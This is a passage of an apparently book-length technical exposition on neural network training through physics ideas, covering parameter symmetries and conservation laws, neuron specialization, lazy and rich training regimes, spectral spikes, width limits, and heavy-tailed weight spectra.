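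A symmetry can also restrict the form of a law. Without an external magnetic field, flipping every cell of the Ising model changes the sign of its magnetization m but not its energy. A formula for the energy in terms of m can therefore contain m² or m⁴, but not m or m³.

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, roughly speaking, every continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding conserved quantity. Total energy stays constant if the laws don't change over time, and total momentum stays constant if they are the same everywhere in space. Conserved quantities make good macroscopic variables because the collisions that erase most other details of a gas can't change them.

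### States less symmetric than their laws

A large system can settle into a state that is less symmetric than the laws it obeys. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) illustrates this with molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with nitrogen at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of physics apply equally to this pyramid and its mirror image, and the nitrogen atom slips through the base about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does this at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image at normal temperatures.

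In a large crystal, the atoms can all shift slightly in one direction and give the crystal an electric polarity. The opposite polarity has the same energy, but the crystal wouldn't switch to it by itself within the age of the universe. A law for such a crystal needs an extra variable for the polarity, even though the underlying laws favour neither direction.

Averaging over many samples restores the symmetry. Living things make sugar molecules that all twist the same way, but Anderson points out that a chemical reaction near equilibrium makes, on average, equal numbers of molecules that twist each way. The average twist is then zero, even though every molecule is twisted.

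### The symmetries of a network

Several changes to a neural network's weights leave its output the same for every input:

- Two hidden neurons in the same layer can trade places if each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 240 neurons has 240! equivalent arrangements, which is more than 10^468.
- Multiplying the weights and bias that enter a ReLU neuron by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, has no effect. The neuron's value becomes c times larger, and the outgoing weights cancel the change.
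- An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and measures how well two tokens match by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. Rotating all queries and keys together leaves these sums unchanged. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its query and key, which leaves fewer rotations of this kind.

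Swapping neurons is a discrete symmetry, because two neurons are either swapped or not. Rescaling and rotation are continuous symmetries, so they might come with conserved quantities.

### A conserved difference between layers

The network with two weights has the output u = aw, which stays the same if a grows by some factor and w shrinks by the same factor. A tiny change of this kind moves the weights in the direction (a, −w). The loss doesn't change in that direction, so its gradient is perpendicular to it. The direction (a, −w) is also the one in which ½(a² − w²) rises fastest. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, therefore keeps a² − w² constant. This constant made it possible to eliminate K from the equations for this network.

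Whole layers have a similar constant. Two adjacent linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ compute W₂W₁x, so the loss depends only on the product M = W₂W₁. If the matrix G lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of M, the chain rule gives

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂). Their difference, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, therefore stays constant for any data and any loss. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls this difference the imbalance.

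A layer of ReLUs has fewer continuous symmetries and so fewer constants. For each hidden neuron, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights, stays constant under gradient flow. In the network with 240 hidden neurons and 720 parameters, these 240 constants leave 480 numbers free to vary, the minimum needed to reproduce the network's whole function. The conservation laws therefore remove the redundancy from the description, but they aren't enough to produce a law in a few variables.

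The analogy with Noether's theorem is also imperfect. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) examined a linear network with two 2-by-2 weight matrices. It has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. Rotation of the hidden layer is the symmetry that has no conserved quantity of its own.

Under gradient flow, a symmetry provides a conserved quantity only if it moves the weights in the direction in which some function rises fastest. For example, (a, −w) is that direction for ½(a² − w²). Rotational symmetry doesn't meet this condition. A full rotation returns the weights to where they started, so any function of the weights must return to its starting value and can't have risen all the way round. Rotational symmetry does conserve angular momentum in mechanics, but gradient flow has no momentum.

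Conversely, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that independent conserved quantities always give independent symmetries of the loss, at least for small changes. They also derive the full set of conservation laws for standard attention layers with several heads.

### Finite steps and noise

Actual training takes finite steps, which break these conservation laws. In the two-weight network, let e = u − 2 be the error. One step of gradient descent replaces a with a − ηew and w with w − ηea. Squaring both new weights and subtracting shows that the step multiplies a² − w² by exactly 1 − η²e².

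If training starts at (2, ½), a² − w² is initially 3.75. It falls by about 0.1% before the error vanishes with a learning rate of 0.01, and by about 1.4% with a learning rate of 0.1, so the conservation law is a good approximation in both cases.

With a learning rate of 0.4, the conservation law fails badly. Gradient flow would bring the network to zero error with a sharpness, equal to K there, of about 5.5. Gradient descent can't settle at that point because the sharpness is above the threshold 2/η = 5. Instead, the output swings above and below 2, and the large errors reduce a² − w² to about 2. This lowers the sharpness at zero error to about 4.5, which is below the threshold, so the swings die out. Training settles in this example only because the conservation law breaks. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) studies symmetry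 breaking in this regime for larger networks.

Noise has a slower, continuing effect. Suppose the desired output varies randomly between 1.5 and 2.5 from batch to batch, taking only those two values. The error then never vanishes, so a² − w² keeps shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.01, it halves about every 27,000 steps, and a and w gradually become equal. Networks that started with different values of a² − w² obeyed different laws, but noise slowly removes this difference.

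Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and Ganguli (2020) showed in *Neural Mechanics* that the broken laws can remain useful. They corrected the gradient flow equation for finite step size and used it to derive exact formulas for how certain combinations of weights change over time. The formulas apply to large modern architectures and any dataset. According to *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021), broken symmetry can also play an important role in learning, because it automatically adapts the gradients during training.

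### Interchangeable at first, specialized later

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, never changes a network's output, before or after training, but the neurons can still differ from one another. At the start, their weights are independent draws from the same distribution, so they differ only by chance. If two neurons began with identical weights, gradient descent would change both in the same way at every step, and they would stay identical. Random initialization prevents this, and training can then amplify the small initial differences until the neurons do quite different jobs.

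The symmetry holds on average over many training runs. Neuron 17 is as likely as neuron 18 to end up with any given function, much as a chemical reaction is as likely to make a left-handed sugar molecule as a right-handed one. Within one trained network, however, the two neurons have different functions.

A law can still hold for the distribution of neurons, meaning the share with any given set of weights, because swapping two neurons doesn't change that distribution. The mean-field limits of very wide networks are laws of this kind. But there may be no typical neuron. If half the neurons in a layer have an outgoing weight of 1 and half have −1, the average is 0, but no neuron has a weight near 0. The law can also become more complicated as neurons specialize. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a few averages predicted the loss until individual neurons started to match individual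 neurons in the target network.

Anderson speculated that specialization of function might be a later stage of broken symmetry, beyond crystals and information-carrying structures such as DNA. He thought at some point one should stop calling this a loss of symmetry and start calling it "increasing complication".

### What individual neurons do

Researchers have disagreed about how far neurons in large language models specialize. Many neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

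Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped to establish this view, now rejects it. Neurons in many current models can take large positive or large negative values, and Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. But the criteria and tools have changed since then, and Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

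The estimates depend on what counts as one job. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Cammarata counts this as one job that has branched out. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata also cautions that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated, and offers them only as a rough guide.

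*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the name "John" more likely in texts about the Gospels and in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, although its activations alone suggest two unrelated functions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This count would not include a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts on different occasions.

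Other results give less support to the idea that each neuron has one job. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, although different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one dominant role but some are polysemantic.

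This dispute matters less for interchangeability than it might seem, because a neuron with three functions is no easier to exchange for its neighbour than a neuron with one. Interchangeability depends on whether different neurons do different things, and the evidence on both sides indicates that they do. This specialization does not mean that each piece of knowledge depends on one neuron. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

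A population of specialized neurons can still show simple regularities. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations on each token among the neurons they tested and set the rest to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. In all four families of models that use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

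Researchers can measure this trend without knowing what any neuron does, so it concerns macroscopic variables. It isn't yet a law, since the increase in neurons ranged from 1.4-fold in one family to 20-fold in Gemma 3, partly because the families cover different size ranges.

### Why particular axes matter

Individual neurons can specialize because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. For example, a ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the axes, so hidden layers with ReLUs lack the rotational symmetry of linear ones. This may be why single neurons can describe a network's computations compactly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons do this about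 as well as sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler features.

The residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries, or channels. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating all its vectors and adjusting every weight matrix that uses them to compensate would leave the network's output unchanged. Initial weights drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution have no preferred direction, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't introduce one, because rotating the weights rotates the gradient with them. We might therefore expect a channel to mean no more than any other direction in the residual stream.

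Adam, the standard refinement of gradient descent, breaks this symmetry. It divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by practically the same amount, η. A gradient of (1, 0) moves only one weight and produces a step of length η, while a gradient of the same length along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), moves both weights and produces a step of length 1.41η. With 1,024 weights, a gradient spread evenly over all the axes produces a step 32 times as long as a gradient along a single axis does.

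The choice of axes thus affects the path of training. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally concluded that Adam causes individual channels in trained transformers to have special significance. They ruled out two other possible causes, normalization and rounding errors.

Scaling each weight's update separately also changes what training conserves. If a and w in the two-weight network are both positive and always move by equal amounts, a − w stays constant instead of a² − w². Starting from (2, ½), training in very small steps ends near (2.35, 0.85), whereas gradient flow ends near (2.15, 0.93). Both pairs give an output of 2 but differ in sharpness.

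Adam still applies the same rule to every channel, so swapping two channels remains a symmetry. Differences in the random starting weights or the data must therefore determine which channels stand out, including the few outlier channels with extremely large values. The difference in step lengths shows that axes can matter, but it doesn't explain why those values become so large.

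## How training takes a network out of the random regime

Before training, a wide neural network meets the conditions for simple laws largely because its weights are independent draws from the same distribution. The neurons in a layer are therefore interchangeable, no single neuron has much influence, and averages over thousands of them barely differ from one draw of the weights to the next. Separation of scales doesn't matter yet because nothing is changing. A network in this state, or close to it, is in the random regime, where theories that assume independent random weights work well. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and some of these theories fail much sooner than others.

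### Laws for random weights

If a neuron has many inputs and random weights, its weighted sum follows a bell-shaped distribution. Feeding two different inputs x and x′ into the network gives each neuron two such sums, u and v. Their covariance Σ(x, x′) measures how strongly they vary together, and it is the same for every neuron in the layer. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give the rule for the covariance in the next layer:

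Σ_next(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)].

Here φ is the nonlinear function, σ_w² and σ_b² set the spread of the random weights and biases, and E is the average over u and v drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the current layer's covariance. In the limit of infinite width, the network's outputs for any set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, so the network is a Gaussian process.

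In a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, for example, the spread of the sums stays the same from layer to layer. If the correlation between the sums for two unrelated inputs is 0 in the first layer, it is 0.32 in the second, 0.49 in the third and 0.60 in the fourth. Although the network may have billions of weights, the correlation in one layer is enough to calculate the correlation in the next, which is an example of closure with depth in place of time.

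The spectrum of a random weight matrix is just as predictable. Suppose a matrix W has p rows and q columns, with p ≥ q, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ²/p. According to the Marchenko-Pastur law, if W is very large, the eigenvalues of WᵀW fill the range from x₋ = σ²(1 − √(q/p))² to x₊ = σ²(1 + √(q/p))², with none outside it. Within this range, the density of eigenvalues is proportional to √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋))/x. For a layer with 4,096 neurons, 1,024 inputs and σ = 1, the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. The matrix's shape and σ are thus enough to determine the eigenvalue histogram of a matrix with more than four million weights. This works for a single matrix because the spectrum is self-averaging, as *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) notes.

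### Lazy and rich training

How quickly training breaks these laws depends on how the network's output scales with its width. In a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the output is a sum of N contributions. At first these are random and largely cancel, so the sum is only of order √N, and dividing it by √N gives an output of order 1. Gradient descent then changes the contributions in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. To change the output by 1, each contribution has to change by only about 1/√N, or about 1% in a network with 10,000 neurons.

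The learning operator K (the neural tangent kernel) converts errors into the rate at which the outputs change. It is an average over all the neurons, so if every neuron changes by about 1%, K changes by about 1% too. In the limit of infinite width, K doesn't change at all during training and is the same for every random start. The current outputs on the training examples are then enough to determine how those outputs change. This law is exact in this lazy limit, but it has one variable for each output on each training example, so it isn't a law in a few variables.

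Fixed features can severely limit what a lazy network learns. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) examined networks whose width and number of training examples both grow in proportion to the number of input variables. When the inputs are normally distributed, fitting the data with the initial features or the initial tangent kernel does no better than the best linear function of the inputs, even if the target is highly nonlinear. Lazy training may still describe part of current practice, as Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly lazy.

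Dividing the sum by N instead of √N leads to rich training. The output starts close to zero, and changing it by 1 requires each neuron's term in the sum to change by about 1, however wide the network is. The learning rate has to grow with the width for this to happen in a reasonable time. The neurons' features then change substantially even in an infinitely wide network, so the tangent kernel changes too.

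A different law survives. Let ρ(a, w) be the distribution of neurons, where w is a neuron's list of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. As the width goes to infinity, this distribution follows the equation

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ).

With a squared-error loss, Ψ(a, w) is the average over the training examples of the network's current error times aφ(w·x). Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, which changes as the neurons move because their combined output determines the errors. Each neuron contributes only a 1/N share of that output, so it responds almost entirely to the combined effect of the others, as a star does in a large galaxy. For a version of training that adds artificial noise to each step, Huang and Deng report a proof that, under certain conditions, the gap per neuron between a finite network and this limit shrinks to order 1/N after long training.

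Width is not the only thing that determines whether training is lazy or rich. Simon and colleagues demonstrate both in a network of fixed size, by reproducing an earlier experiment. They trained a "student" with 200 ReLU neurons to match the output of a "teacher" with three. The input had only two entries, so each neuron's incoming weights were a point in a plane. The student's output was

(α/200) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

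where α is a constant chosen before training. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably, and their directions clustered around those of the three teacher neurons. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. A large α makes small weight changes have a large effect on the output, so the student can reduce its errors without rearranging its neurons.

Simon and colleagues compare this to bending a material. A weak force deforms it slightly without changing its internal structure, while a strong force rearranges its atoms.

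### A spike in a random matrix

Training can create recognizable structure in a weight matrix in a single step. Ba and colleagues analysed the first gradient step on the incoming weights of a network with one hidden layer. The output starts near zero, so the errors are close to the targets y, apart from their sign. Gradient descent therefore changes neuron i's incoming weights by roughly

aᵢ × (average slope of φ) × (average of yx over the training examples),

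times the learning rate. The last factor is a vector, and it is the same for every neuron. The step thus pushes all neurons along one line, by amounts proportional to their outgoing weights. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and Ba and colleagues prove that the first gradient approaches such a matrix as the network and the data grow.

Adding a rank-one matrix of strength θ to a random one leaves the bulk of the spectrum unchanged, but it may produce one extra eigenvalue outside the bulk, called a spike. (The strength is the largest factor by which the rank-one matrix can stretch a vector.) Whether the spike appears depends on a threshold named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In the form Forner and colleagues use, it appears if θ² exceeds σ²√(q/p), and its eigenvalue is then

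(θ² + σ²)(θ² + σ²q/p)/θ².

For the layer with 4,096 neurons and 1,024 inputs, the threshold is θ² = 0.5.

| Strength squared (θ²) | Largest eigenvalue | Outside the bulk? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | No |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | No |
| 1 | 2.50 | Yes |
| 4 | 5.31 | Yes |

Below the threshold, noise hides the added structure, so the top eigenvector is almost unrelated to it. Above the threshold, the eigenvector increasingly aligns with the structure. For a gradient step, this means one direction in the weights begins to match the linear part of the target function.

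The individual weights may hardly change. If the rank-one part is spread evenly over the matrix, a strength of θ² = 4 changes a weight by only about 6% of its typical initial size. Yet the largest eigenvalue more than doubles, because the small changes add up along one direction.

A trained layer presumably contains more than one such direction. Forner and colleagues extended the theory to matrices in which a fixed share r of the directions carry signals of equal strength. The signals then spread into a continuous band, which separates from the noise only at a higher strength. For small r, the threshold increases by an amount proportional to r^(1/3), so it rises steeply at first. In the example layer, if 1% of the directions carry signals, the leading term of their formula raises the threshold for θ² from 0.5 to about 0.7. Many signals, unlike a few, also distort the noise bulk. An unbroken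 spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned nothing.

A network can have a spike and still be subject to the limits of random features. Ba and colleagues found that a small first step always improves predictions if both the target and the nonlinear function have a linear part, but the trained features still can't beat the best linear function of the inputs. For any fixed number of small steps, one can calculate the prediction error by replacing the hidden neurons' values with a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. This theory was built for random networks, but it still works after these steps, even though the weights are no longer independent. In simulations, it began to fail when training continued for longer.

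Learning a nonlinear target requires a much larger step. In Ba and colleagues' analysis, a learning rate that grows as √N changes each weight by about its initial size, and the network can then outperform every linear function on some targets. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) also finds that a moderate step produces a spike but does not let the network learn more than a linear model can.

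Between these extremes, the number of spikes increases with the size of the step. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (2023) counts the spikes in the matrix of the hidden neurons' values when the step grows as n^α, where n is the number of training examples. There is one spike if α is between 0 and ¼, two if between ¼ and ⅓, and three if between ⅓ and ⅜. The first spike corresponds to a linear feature of the input, the second to that feature's square, and the third to its cube.

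These counts depend on simplified data. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a rank-two matrix often approximates the gradient better than a rank-one matrix. The picture of a few spikes above an unchanged bulk also applies mainly to early training. Later the bulk can change too, and whole spectra can follow power laws even if the individual weights have no heavy tail (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, 2026).

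### How far theory follows feature learning

The equation for the distribution of neurons becomes unwieldy in networks with many layers. An alternative is dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. It replaces the millions of interacting weights with a single representative neuron that responds to a random signal and to its own past activity. Averages over many copies of this neuron must reproduce the signal and the effect of past activity, so researchers solve the equations by repeatedly simulating the neuron and updating the averages. Huang and Deng explain that the macroscopic variables are covariances between features at different times and similar quantities for gradients and responses.

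The equations for these variables form a closed system even while the features change, so the theory doesn't need to track individual neurons. But the number of variables can be extremely large. A covariance needs an entry for each pair of training examples at each pair of times, so 100 examples and 1,000 steps give 10 billion entries for one layer.

In simple cases, the result of training can be much more compact. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) derives the features an infinitely wide linear network has at the end of training. Training adds a spike to the initial kernel in the direction of the target. Random variation in the training data adds noise to this direction, but the noise disappears as the dataset grows.

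Another approach is to keep the usual scaling and correct for finite width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) argues that the infinitely wide network under that scaling is a poor model of deep networks because its neurons don't interact and it learns no new features. At finite width, interactions appear as corrections that are small in wide networks.

Depth makes these corrections larger because each layer adds a small random deviation from the infinite-width prediction and passes the result to the next layer. According to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), the corrections in ordinary feedforward networks become important when depth grows in proportion to width. A network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a depth-to-width ratio of only 0.8%. Transformers, however, differ from the networks in these calculations because they have attention and a residual stream.

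Recurrent networks leave the infinite-width limit much sooner because they apply the same matrix at every step, so its random deviations repeat instead of partly cancelling. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* describes earlier work that puts the breakdown at a number of steps proportional to √n for a network of width n. If the constant of proportionality is near 1, a network of width 1,024 reaches that point after about 32 steps.

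Most tractable theories also assume that a network is extremely wide or extremely narrow compared with its input, or that it has far more weights than training examples. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) avoided these assumptions. They studied networks with d inputs and hidden layers whose width is proportional to d. The number of training examples is proportional to d², so it is comparable to the number of weights. They argue that large language models are in a similar regime, since developers usually increase the data and the number of weights together.

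Barbier and colleagues calculated how well the best possible student network could learn from a teacher network with random weights and the same architecture. With little data, the student can capture some of the teacher's behaviour without matching its hidden weights. Past a certain amount of data, individual student neurons begin to specialize, meaning that they match particular teacher neurons, and the error falls further. Specialization happens first in the layers nearest the input, and some neurons in a layer specialize before others. A model with fixed random features performed worse than the specialized student even when it had about three times as many parameters.

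The theory therefore still applies past the point where simple averages over neurons failed in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which shows that a network can specialize and still follow statistical laws. But it needs additional macroscopic variables, and it describes only what the student has learned by the end, not the path of training. Real training algorithms can also get stuck in worse solutions that the theory predicts, depending on the teacher's output weights.

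### The Discretization Hypothesis

All infinite-width theories raise the question of whether real networks are wide enough. Simon and colleagues write that many theorists regard most practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates the continuous atmosphere with a grid. Simon and colleagues call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size usually makes a network worse and is worth accepting only to save data, memory, time or computing. The hypothesis would be false if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Simon and colleagues note that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

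If this is true, sufficiently wide networks should all behave alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training networks of many widths. They used the maximal update parameterization, a set of rules that extends the 1/N scaling to deep networks so that every layer keeps learning features as width grows. Since nobody can train an infinitely wide network, they compared each network with wider ones.

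On a set of five million small images, networks with as few as 128 channels per layer had almost the same loss as much wider ones throughout training. ImageNet's larger photographs required a width of about 512, and transformers trained on Wikipedia articles from Wikitext-103 required about 4,000. These widths are all within the range engineers use. The networks also became more alike in their predictions for individual examples, their attention patterns and the similarities between their internal features.

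On the harder tasks, this agreement gradually broke down during training. Narrow networks fell behind first, and the width needed for agreement kept rising. Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million words, so a width of 4,000 may not be enough for a language model trained on thousands of times more text. Insufficient width may also help explain why the language models in *PolyPythias*, which were at most 1,024 wide, often disagreed on individual questions.

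Random variation accounts for only part of the difference between widths. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different random starts, which removes the variation between them. The average still performed worse than one wide network, so narrow networks have a systematic error too. This is compatible with the hypothesis, because a coarse grid also distorts a weather forecast in ways that averaging repeated runs can't remove.

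Repeating the training data weakened the agreement further. Even among the widest networks, the loss on the training data did not converge, although performance on new images did. With many passes through the data, wider networks were not always better.

Tuning experiments help explain why some properties converge sooner than others. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, trained small Llama-style transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was also nearly the best at every larger width, even though the loss kept falling as width increased. The part of the loss that greater width could remove shrank in proportion to width to the power −0.52, so halving it took almost four times the width.

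They then split each layer's progress into two parts: the 60 directions that reduced the loss most, and all the others. The leading 60 produced most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The other directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training. In a separate experiment on images, the leading directions mainly helped with easy examples and the others with hard ones. A narrow network may follow the infinite-width limit closely in some respects while missing much of what a wider one learns.

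The best learning rate can also stay the same over a range of widths and then change at larger ones. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' artificial tasks, it jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so tests on smaller networks would have given the wrong value for larger ones. With Muon, which makes a step about equally strong in many directions, the best learning rate shifted more with width than it did with Adam. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) traces some failures of Muon's family of optimizers to the infinite-width limit, where the gradient is concentrated in a few directions, whereas at realistic widths and with large batches it is spread over many. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that learning rates carry over between widths mainly early in training unless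 one also adjusts weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a network's size can be taken to infinity in several ways. Simon and colleagues point out that taking width to infinity with a fixed dataset can't reproduce how loss depends on model size, so a theory of that relation probably has to let model size and data grow together. There are also different ways to take depth to infinity. If each layer's contribution to the residual stream shrinks in proportion to 1/depth, the stream changes smoothly from layer to layer in the limit. If it shrinks as 1/√depth, the stream moves more like a particle in Brownian motion. Transformers in these two limits learn qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which limit better describes finite transformers.

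In Vyas and colleagues' image classifiers, the sums entering the neurons of the last block followed a bell curve before training and clearly did not afterwards. Their distribution after training was still almost the same in all the wider networks, which is evidence that it follows a law, but not that the law is simple. The original bell curve can be derived from the spread of the random weights with a short calculation, whereas the later shape also depends on the data and the course of training. A network that leaves the random regime therefore no longer follows the laws that rely on independent weights, but its population of neurons can still follow another law, which may be much harder to calculate.

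## Heavy-tailed weight spectra

The eigenvalues of a large layer with independent random weights stop at the sharp edge that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts. In many layers, training replaces this edge with a long tail of large eigenvalues, which thins out roughly as a power law. Charles Martin, Michael Mahoney and their collaborators have argued since the late 2010s that the exponent of this tail indicates how well a layer has learned.

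### Measuring the exponent

The measurement needs only the weights. For a layer with matrix W, one computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, picks a cutoff λ_min, and fits a density proportional to λ^(−α) to the eigenvalues above it. Martin uses a standard maximum-likelihood method, which tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the closest fit. The estimate for a given cutoff is

α = 1 + 1/⟨ln(λ/λ_min)⟩,

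where the angle brackets mean an average over the eigenvalues above the cutoff. If these eigenvalues have a geometric mean of 2.7 times the cutoff, α is 2. A geometric mean of 1.6 times the cutoff gives α = 3, and 7.4 times gives α = 1.5. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change α, because the formula contains only ratios.

The exponent α determines how quickly the largest eigenvalues fall off. The k-th largest is roughly proportional to k^(−1/(α−1)), so the tenth largest is about a hundredth of the largest at α = 1.5, a tenth at α = 2, and a third at α = 3.

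The eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to the sum of the squares of all the weights. At α = 2, half as many eigenvalues lie between 2 and 4 as between 1 and 2, but they are twice as large, so every doubling of scale contributes the same amount to this sum. The contributions shrink towards the top of the spectrum if α is above 2 and grow if it is below 2, in which case a few of the largest eigenvalues can make up most of the sum.

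### Ordinary weights in an unusual arrangement

The individual weights of trained layers generally have no heavy tail, as Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) emphasize in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. An artificial example shows how the eigenvalues can have a heavy tail when the weights don't. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with an average of 1, so the largest is about 134. If the eigenvectors point in random directions, each weight is a sum of 1,000 contributions, and the largest contribution accounts for only 13% of the weight's variance. The distribution of the weights is therefore close to a bell curve.

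Shuffling the million weights into random positions in the matrix doesn't change their histogram, but the largest eigenvalue falls from 134 to about 4, the edge for a random square matrix. The tail therefore came entirely from the arrangement of the weights, so a heavy-tailed spectrum in a layer with ordinary-looking weights is evidence that training has made the weights depend on one another.

### The claim that α should be near 2

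Martin and Mahoney (2021) sorted trained layers into "five-plus-one" phases according to their spectra. The phases run from spectra that still look random, through random spectra with a few spikes, to spectra with heavier and heavier tails. Regularization means restraining a network so that it doesn't merely memorize its training data. Martin and Mahoney called their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization because they think training can do this by itself.

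In Martin's current version, the best layers have an α near 2. An α well above 2 means that a layer has learned too little, and an α below 2 means that it has overfitted, or learned peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Martin bases this on observations of hundreds of models and thousands of layers, made with a program called WeightWatcher. He develops the program and runs a company, Calculation Consulting, so he has a professional interest in the exponent being useful.

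Martin gives two reasons why α = 2 should be special. First, it is the edge of self-averaging. Below it, a few eigenvalues can dominate the layer, and the directions they amplify may depend on accidents of the training sample. Second, under a renormalization that coarse-grains the spectrum by removing small eigenvalues step by step, α = 2 is the only exponent at which each band of scales contributes equally.

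These reasons overlap, since both depend on whether the largest terms dominate a sum of eigenvalues. It is also unclear why that sum should determine accuracy. Martin starts from an approximate formula for how much a layer contributes to accuracy and keeps only its leading term, which is the average eigenvalue in the tail. Kim's spin-glass theorem shows that the exponent at which self-averaging fails can differ between quantities, so test accuracy might have a different threshold or none. Martin presents the theory as a proposal and doesn't claim to prove that training converges to α = 2.

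### Where the tails could come from

Hodgkinson and colleagues compare several possible origins of heavy-tailed spectra. Trained weights are not independent and mostly lack heavy tails, which counts against the simplest origin, heavy-tailed weights. These produce a heavy-tailed spectrum when they are independent and their tail is heavy enough.

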